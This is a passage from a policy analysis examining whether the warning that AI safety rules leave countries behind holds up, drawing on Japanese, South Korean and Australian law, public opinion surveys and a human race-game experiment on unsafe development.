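The panels recommended a light law, although these opinions could have justified a strict one. They argued that Japanese companies obey the law so carefully that a new rule could make them hesitate over research and new services more than the rule required. They also warned that in such a fast-changing field, excessive regulation could damage Japan's competitiveness far into the future. This version of the left-behind argument has a specific and plausible mechanism, but the panels offered no measurement of it. Careful companies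 may also hold back when they do not know what the law requires, in which case clearer rules would encourage them.

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes it as a direct response to low AI adoption and investment. The Act has no penalties, and companies need only make an effort to cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate violations of people's rights and give advice. In serious cases it may also be able to publish the names of companies, which could hurt firms that depend on their reputation.

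Japan's cabinet later approved a national AI plan under the Act, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. A draft of the plan aimed to raise public use of AI to 50 percent and eventually to 80 percent, according to a Japanese news agency report cited by ManageEngine, a software company.

### South Korea's binding law

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Framework Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must manage the risks of "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and energy, protect users, keep humans in charge and explain results as far as the technology allows. They must also tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the law bans no uses of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the largest fine is 30 million won, about $21,000. The government promised not to impose fines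 for at least the first year.

South Korean start-ups still complained about the law. Shortly before it took effect, the Startup Alliance, an industry group, reported that only about 2 percent of the AI start-ups it surveyed had a formal plan to comply. It warned that the law's vague wording would push companies towards the safest possible products, and one of its leaders asked why South Korea had to go first. These warnings were mainly about producing AI, not using it. A fine of $21,000 is unlikely to drive a company abroad, so the main burdens would be legal fees and overcautious design.

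AI use was higher in South Korea than in Japan. Microsoft estimated that about 31 percent of working-age people in South Korea used AI in late 2025, compared with 28 percent in the United States. The Korean share had risen by almost five percentage points in six months, while companies were preparing for the country's AI law. This is evidence against the idea that a coming law deters AI use in general, but it is weak evidence about hospitals and power companies, which face the law's heaviest requirements.

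### Do safety rules raise adoption?

Rules can raise adoption through trust only if they make AI safer, people notice, and distrust is what stops people from using it. There is some evidence that distrust matters. The Japanese panels cited a survey of 620 people who were unsure about using generative AI or unwilling to use it. About 22 percent said they would want to use it if there were a proper system for monitoring and auditing it, and a similar share said the same about rules on privacy and data leaks. But people often do not act as they tell surveys they would, so even 22 percent may overstate how many would start using it.

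Japanese businesses made a similar point. 新経済連盟, a federation of technology companies, said in *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書* (January 2025) that many firms were uneasy about AI's unstable quality, and that safety urgently needed to improve if AI was to spread. The panels whose draft it was commenting on suggested voluntary certification, with incentives for firms that obtained it. This could build trust without a mandatory rule if buyers recognised the certificate.

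Comparisons between countries do not support a simple link between trust in AI and use of it. The Productivity Commission cites a Stanford study that ranked Australia, the United States, Germany and Britain as the least optimistic countries about AI. But it also cites a World Bank study that placed Australia among the top ten countries for ChatGPT visits per person. American workers also use AI more than European ones.

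People can also worry about AI and still use it regularly. In February 2026, researchers for a Japanese government consumer body surveyed 1,442 users of generative AI, according to *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成 AI調査* (2026). About 60 percent worried about false information, and similar shares worried about privacy and losing the ability to think for themselves. Yet about 70 percent used generative AI at least once a week. More than half trusted it, though using it may have led them to trust it. The Center for Data Innovation argues that trust usually grows with experience of a technology, so more rules may add little trust once basic protections exist.

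The GDPR is a better test because EU lawmakers also justified it as a way to build trust and so encourage people to use digital services. ITIF (2018), the Center's parent organisation, compared survey data from 21 countries and found that basic data protection can promote trust and use, but found no evidence that stricter rules increase them further. The survey covered a single year, so it could not show what happened when a country changed its law.

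*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (Miller, Schmitt and Skiera, 2024) tracks 6,286 websites from 10 months before the GDPR took effect to 18 months after, and estimates how many visits they would have had without the law. Weekly visits per site were about 5 percent below that estimate in the first three months and about 10 percent below it after 18 months. The law may still have made people trust websites more, but any resulting gain in visits was too small to offset its other effects, such as consent notices and less targeted advertising.

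Supporters of regulation often point to aviation and medicines. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, report that an airline passenger's chance of a fatal crash on each departure fell from 1 in 25,000 in the United States or Canada in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million in the United States or the EU now. They credit strict rules with this improvement and with greater public confidence, but do not measure the effect on how many people fly. Better engines and navigation also made flying safer, and cheaper tickets attracted passengers.

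The mechanism is convincing for aviation, though. A crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, so a careful airline gains from a rule that also binds careless ones. The same could be true of AI in hospitals or banks, where one serious failure might make people distrust the whole field. It is less likely to be true of chatbots, which people keep using despite their frequent mistakes.

Drug regulation shows that a rule can increase trust and reduce supply at the same time. After the drug thalidomide caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies, the US Congress in 1962 required companies to run rigorous trials before selling a new drug. The law probably helped patients and doctors trust the drugs that passed. But the economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs per year fell by more than half afterwards.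 Drug research became less productive in Britain too, so the American law probably explains only part of the fall.

The trust claim is most plausible for products whose quality buyers cannot judge and whose failures are serious, such as medical AI. It is a weak reason to expect general AI rules to raise everyday use.

### Lags that began without AI rules

Japan clearly lagged in using AI, while South Korea had no obvious lag behind the United States. Australia's consumers did not lag, but its firms seem to use AI less than firms elsewhere. In early 2025, 82 percent of Australian firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, compared with 33 percent of those with fewer than five. The Productivity Commission thought generally low business investment might explain part of the lag, and was unsure how much policy mattered.

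Neither Japan nor Australia had a binding AI law when these lags were measured, so the left-behind argument there is a forecast that rules would make an existing lag worse. Privacy law or fear of future rules may have discouraged some firms from using AI. But Japan's low use has simpler explanations, such as a shortage of IT staff, which a light law would not fix.

Japan's lag may not last long, since the share of people who had used generative AI nearly tripled in the year before its AI law. Nobody has estimated what the Australian guardrails, which never took effect, would have cost or how much harm they would have prevented. In South Korea, the small fines and the grace period keep the direct cost of the rules low, but they also reduce the pressure on firms to prevent harm.

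### What the figures since each decision can show

| Country | Decision | Recent measure of use | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Dropped the guardrails, December 2025 | Over a third of small and medium firms | Early 2025, before the decision |
| Japan | Passed a law without penalties, May 2025 | 55% of people aged 10 or over | February 2026, after the decision |
| South Korea | Binding law took effect, January 2026 | About 31% of working-age people | Late 2025, before the law took effect |

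Only the Japanese figure comes from after the decision. Use in Japan seems to have doubled, from 26.7 to 55 percent, but the two figures come from different surveys, which may have reached different kinds of people. The light law could hardly have changed so many people's habits in nine months, since it mainly sets up a government headquarters and a plan. Use was also rising quickly before the law and rose almost everywhere in this period.

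Australian figures from 2026 will be even harder to interpret, because dropping the proposed guardrails left the law as it was. If firms had been waiting for a decision on the guardrails, adoption should speed up most in the high-risk uses that the guardrails would have covered. A general rise would be weak evidence that firms had been waiting, since AI also became better and cheaper.

South Korea offers the best test of whether AI rules slow adoption. As in the EU, researchers could compare high-risk uses with ordinary ones, such as hospitals with advertising agencies, and then compare the results with Japan, which has no such duties. Korean hospitals should fall further behind advertising agencies than Japanese hospitals do if the law slows adoption, and gain ground if it builds trust. Any effect of fines will appear only after the grace period, in 2027 at the earliest. Trust may take longer,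 because patients will probably judge the law by how the authorities handle the first serious failure.

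## How the argument affects support for safety rules

Even a mistaken warning about falling behind can change a law if the people who decide believe it. Voters, politicians and technology developers may react to such a warning quite differently. Recent surveys and experiments on AI provide the most evidence about voters and the least about the politicians who write the rules.

### Safety against innovation in seven countries

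Asking people whether they want AI to be safe reveals little, because hardly anyone says no. In a conjoint experiment, people instead choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States.

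Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and war. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation in AI. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally.

People chose safety proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points that was roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features. Both proposals had the same purpose in about 43 percent of pairs, which pulls these figures towards 50. When the purposes differed, people must have chosen safety about 60 percent of the time. That is a clear preference, but a much smaller majority than in most polls on AI rules.

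The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weakest in India and China. In China it was too small to distinguish from zero in the main analysis. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in India and China care more about growth through technology. Fear of falling behind is a less likely explanation, because Brazil and South Africa have smaller AI industries than India or China but showed a stronger preference for safety.

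Elites cared less about safety than other people did. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 who had none of these, and found that the preference for safety was 8.5 points smaller in the elite group. They had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. Elites also preferred government rules to company rules more strongly than the others did, so they were not simply taking industry's side.

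None of the proposals mentioned a rival country or warned that a rule would slow anyone down, so the experiment measures people's views before they hear the left-behind argument. One answer to that argument is to make rules jointly with rivals, but the experiment points to a difficulty with this. People in five of the countries preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference.

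### Polls that mention China

Some American polls do state the trade-off. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if these might cost the United States its lead over China. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to prefer stricter rules, but more of them chose regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 Change Research survey, a majority also preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally.

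The surveys are the most direct evidence that the argument fails with voters. But a question about the country possibly losing its lead leaves out how likely that is, how long the loss would last and what its consequences would be. Respondents also give up nothing by answering. Swartz names no outside sponsor for the surveys.

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which conducts polling on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters and published the results as *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). On most questions, respondents had to choose between two policies.

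| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |

The 78 percent in the first row shows that few voters want no rules at all, but it does not show how many would accept a rule that had drawbacks for the country. The result depends on how the survey described the position of opponents of regulation. According to AIPI, the option of no regulation made users responsible for any illegal activity, whereas the usual case against strict rules is that they would slow American companies and help China.

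AIPI also found that voters' support for a ban on local data centres depended on the alternative. When the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban, but only 38 percent did when the alternative was data centres with safety requirements. The left-behind argument changes the comparison in a similar way, because people weigh a safety rule against Chinese dominance instead of against having no rule. The Change Research surveys suggest that most voters still choose the rule, but probably by a smaller margin.

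The format of a question also affects the answers. Between 82 and 86 percent of the voters AIPI surveyed agreed with statements such as a call for a guaranteed off switch on the most powerful systems. These figures are probably the least reliable in the report, because people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. When AIPI asked about federal oversight in eight other ways, support ranged from 59 to 78 percent, partly because the proposals differed.

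*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, describes a poll that found more support for AI guardrails and copyright protection than for the view that America must lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear losing work to AI, commissioned the poll and had an interest in the result. A person can also hold all of these opinions at once, so their relative popularity does not show what people would give up if they had to choose.

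### Americans also want to lead

Surveys that ask only about leadership in AI find plenty of support for it. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a 0-to-10 scale, and 37 percent gave it a 10. RAND concluded that the public broadly shared the White House's view of AI as a race for dominance.

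Support for US leadership looks much weaker in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), where 43 percent of 3,488 adults called it extremely or very important. But another 34 percent called it somewhat important, for a total of 77 percent. The gap between the two surveys may come more from their answer scales than from differences in opinion.

Neither survey contradicts the Change Research results, because neither asked people to give anything up for US leadership. In the March 2025 survey that Swartz describes, a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress. Older people, who worry most about AI, may also care most about US leadership in it. Among people aged 65 and over, 56 percent told Pew Research Center that US leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. In AIPI's survey, 73 percent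 of the oldest voters were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of the youngest.

Many Americans also think that China already leads in AI. Pew found that 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing it, while only 12 percent thought the United States was. The rest thought the two were about equal or were not sure. A warning that a rule will make the country lose its lead means little to someone who believes that China is already ahead. Some of the voters who told Change Research that they would risk the lead may have thought the United States no longer had one.

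### Testing whether the warning changes minds

A poll of people's choices cannot show whether hearing the left-behind argument would change them. To test that, researchers have to present the argument to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 American survey report, describes an early attempt.

All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles.

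- **Stay ahead.** The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The article quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- **Risk of war.** An arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely. The article quoted Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity.** This article gave the same warning about war and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone.

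People then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if that worsened the race. The other was that the country should cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

The article about staying ahead made little difference to either answer. The only article with a clear effect quoted Musk and reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. Many people saw no conflict between the two policies, and their answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated.

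The experiment suggests that the left-behind argument has only a weak effect, but the true effect may be larger. Even participants who were given no article had read that an arms race was beginning, so the article about staying ahead had little to add. The survey also predates ChatGPT and covered military spending, and only its statement on cooperation came close to the subject of safety rules.

A randomised test from late 2025 used a shorter prompt. The research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed 2,911 British adults for *UK Compass*, asking how important it was that Britain develop its own AI capabilities. One group saw only that question, a second saw it with "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" added, and a third saw it with "before China does" added.

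| Answer | No rival named | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely important | 25% | 34% | 32% |
| Extremely or very important | 53% | 63% | 55% |
| Not very important at all | 7% | 5% | 10% |

Dependence on the United States worried people more than a race with China did. About 900 people saw each version, so the two-point rise for China in the middle row could easily be chance. The China wording increased both the strongest support and outright rejection. Among people who had voted in 2024 for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, it raised the share who answered "extremely" or "very" important from 50 to 70 percent. Among Green voters the share fell from 39 to 31 percent, but only about 55 of them can have seen each version, so the drop may also be chance.

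This experiment tests a left-behind message, but not against a safety rule. Someone can want Britain to build AI before China does and still want strict rules for the companies that build it. Respondents later answered questions about several AI policies a second time, and support for regulation had risen in almost every group. But they had also rated AI companies before answering again, so the rise cannot be attributed to any mention of China.

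Another of the survey's questions comes closer to the real dispute. It asked whether AI companies need lawful access to copyrighted material to keep Britain competitive, or whether creators should have to give permission and be paid. Competitiveness was chosen by 17 percent and permission by 70 percent. A large majority thus rejected a British version of the left-behind argument, but on a subject where the victims are easy to picture. The victims of a future catastrophe are harder to picture, and the same report found that a message about long-term risks got the weakest reaction from people as they listened.

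### How Britons rated five messages

That finding comes from a test of five recorded messages. Listeners moved a dial between 0 and 100 to rate how persuasive each one was as it played, and gave a considered rating afterwards. The messages called for an independent AI regulator, payment for creators, a say for workers, safeguards against long-term risks, and a flexible approach that would make Britain a leader in trusted AI.

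The message about leadership scored highest after ten seconds, at 62.5, but its considered rating of 67 was the lowest of the five. The copyright message was rated 75 and the independent regulator 73. Listeners were also divided over the leadership message. Among those the researchers call "Alarmed Populists", who are very worried about AI and distrust the government, its score was 64 while they listened and fell to 61 afterwards. Among "Market Optimists" it rose from 65 to 75.

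The researchers attribute the result to the message's vagueness, since it named nobody responsible, no specific harm and no remedy. That is plausible, but the five messages differed in many ways, so the study cannot show which difference mattered. The message also promised leadership without threatening decline, and a threat might have worked better. The persuasiveness ratings do not show whether the messages changed anyone's mind, because the researchers never compared listeners' views on regulation with those of people who had heard no message.

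*UK Compass* also takes a side in the debate. It advises campaigners on how to win support for stronger AI rules and tells them to avoid comparing AI to a race.

### Who talks about a race

The advice about race metaphors rests on a comparison of how the public and elites describe AI. The survey asked people to explain AI to a friend. The researchers sorted the metaphors in 2,758 answers and compared them with 465 from parliamentary debates, executives' statements, industry testimony, civil service documents, and advocacy and academic writing. About 6 percent of the elite metaphors described a race, and speakers from industry used race metaphors the most. The public hardly ever used them.

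| Metaphor for AI | Public | Elites |
|---|---|---|
| A mind or body | 24% | 5% |
| A machine | 22% | 8% |
| A journey | 2% | 19% |
| A race | Almost none | 6% |

Six percent of the 465 metaphors is only about 28. The two groups were also speaking in different situations, which must explain part of the gap. Someone explaining AI to a friend has little reason to bring up China, whereas a minister defending a policy may have a good one. When RAND asked Americans directly about competition with China, most took it seriously.

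The comparison suggests that politicians hear talk of an AI race from one another and from industry, not from voters. This fits the history of the EU AI Act, where executives and ministers made the argument, and the American campaign against state AI laws.

Surveys of politicians are scarcer. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected officials of American counties, towns and cities in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. Between the two surveys, the share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. ChatGPT had come out in between, and Hatz and colleagues think further sudden advances could produce similar jumps.

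Talk of a race with China was already common in Washington, but these officials still moved towards regulation. However, most of them did not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and companies had little reason to lobby them. Fifty-two percent felt too poorly informed to make such decisions. Legislators who feel the same way may rely more on confident industry forecasts, though the survey did not test this.

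### A race game with safe and unsafe choices

The left-behind argument could also weaken safety without changing any law, if developers who fear losing cut corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this with a game that paired people online to play companies racing each other to develop a technology.

1. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same moment. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe moves them one and a half.
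2. Each player also earns a small payment for the round, which is larger for Unsafe.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds. After that, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so nobody knows when it will end. The expected length is nine rounds.
4. The player who has gone further wins 100 units of the game's money. If they tie, they split it.
5. The winner, or either player in a tie, may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race.

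The payments for each round were as follows.

| Player's own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The chance of a setback depends on how often the player took risks:

$$q = p_{\max}\times\frac{\text{rounds in which the player chose Unsafe}}{\text{all rounds}}.$$

The maximum risk $p_{\max}$ was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

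The prize gives players a strong incentive to take small risks. Suppose that the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 60 percent and the rival always plays Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once gets half a step ahead and wins the whole prize instead of half of it, at a risk of about 7 percent. If both players reason this way and choose Unsafe in every round, they tie, and each can expect about 27 units after allowing for the risk, compared with about 59 if both always chose Safe.

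Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general taste for gambling to predict how often they chose Unsafe. But people chose Unsafe about equally often at both risk levels, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race.

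The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Exploratory searches like this often turn up a few apparent patterns by chance. The strongest pattern was imitation. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high when a rival had just done so. This held in every model that included the rival's last move.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. Four of the six statistical models in the main analysis included the players' positions in the race. Being behind was significantly linked to choosing Unsafe in only one of them, and only just, with a *p*-value of 0.048 against the usual limit of 0.05. The *p*-value in a closely related model was 0.113. In the two simplest models, the estimates pointed slightly the other way, with players who were ahead choosing Unsafe more often.

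Even in the most favourable model, being behind was linked to choosing Unsafe only when both players in a pair had just played Safe. In those pairs, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the same model's estimates imply that those who were ahead took more risks.

The design also makes it hard to say that falling behind caused anything, because players fell behind through their own and their rivals' earlier choices, not by random assignment. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these links should not be read as causal. Every player had a rival, so the game cannot show how people would behave without competition.

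One rule of the game also favours the result in the title. Only the winner or tied players can suffer a setback, so a losing player can take risks without facing one unless they catch up. A real laboratory that comes second can still cause a disaster. The setback also hurts only the player who took the risk, while a failure of advanced AI could harm many other people. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, funded Han's work on the project.

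If imitation is the real pattern, that is an argument for regulation, because a law that binds every company in a country removes much of the reason to copy a reckless competitor. Such a law does nothing about reckless competitors abroad, however, which are the ones the left-behind argument describes. An agreement between countries could restrain them, but only if each side could check that the other was complying.

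### Voters, legislators and missing evidence

On the evidence so far, the argument persuades few voters when it competes with a concrete safety rule. But voters' opinions may constrain politicians less than the polls imply. *UK Compass* found that people are deeply worried about AI but don't see it as a priority of its own. A politician can go against a large majority on such an issue and lose few votes. AIPI found that only 16 percent of likely voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, yet the idea has repeatedly returned to Congress.

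Policymakers vary in how they respond to the "left behind" argument. The US Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously, while France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. This may be because those three governments had companies to protect and were negotiating in closed meetings. If so, the argument works best on policymakers who are responsible for an industry and do not have to defend their decisions to voters immediately.

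These cases do not prove that the argument persuaded anyone. A government that already wants to help a national company has reason to talk about falling behind, whether or not it believes the forecast. The surveys cannot settle this either, because they cover ordinary people and local officials rather than national legislators, who are much harder to recruit.

A better experiment would take one realistic rule, such as mandatory testing before release, and randomly vary what people hear about it. Some would hear nothing more. Others would hear that the rule would put their country behind, with or without an estimate of how far and for how long. Another group would hear the warning and a reply, for example that the tests take six weeks and the lead is six months. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

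The researchers would need to run the same experiment with legislators' advisers as well as voters, since advisers are easier to recruit than legislators and do much of the drafting. They should also ask participants beforehand which country they think is ahead. If the warning works mainly on people who believe their country leads, it should be more effective in Washington than with the American public, most of whom do not think the United States is ahead. In Europe, where nearly everyone in the debate accepts that the continent is behind, the warning would have to appeal to the hope of catching up.
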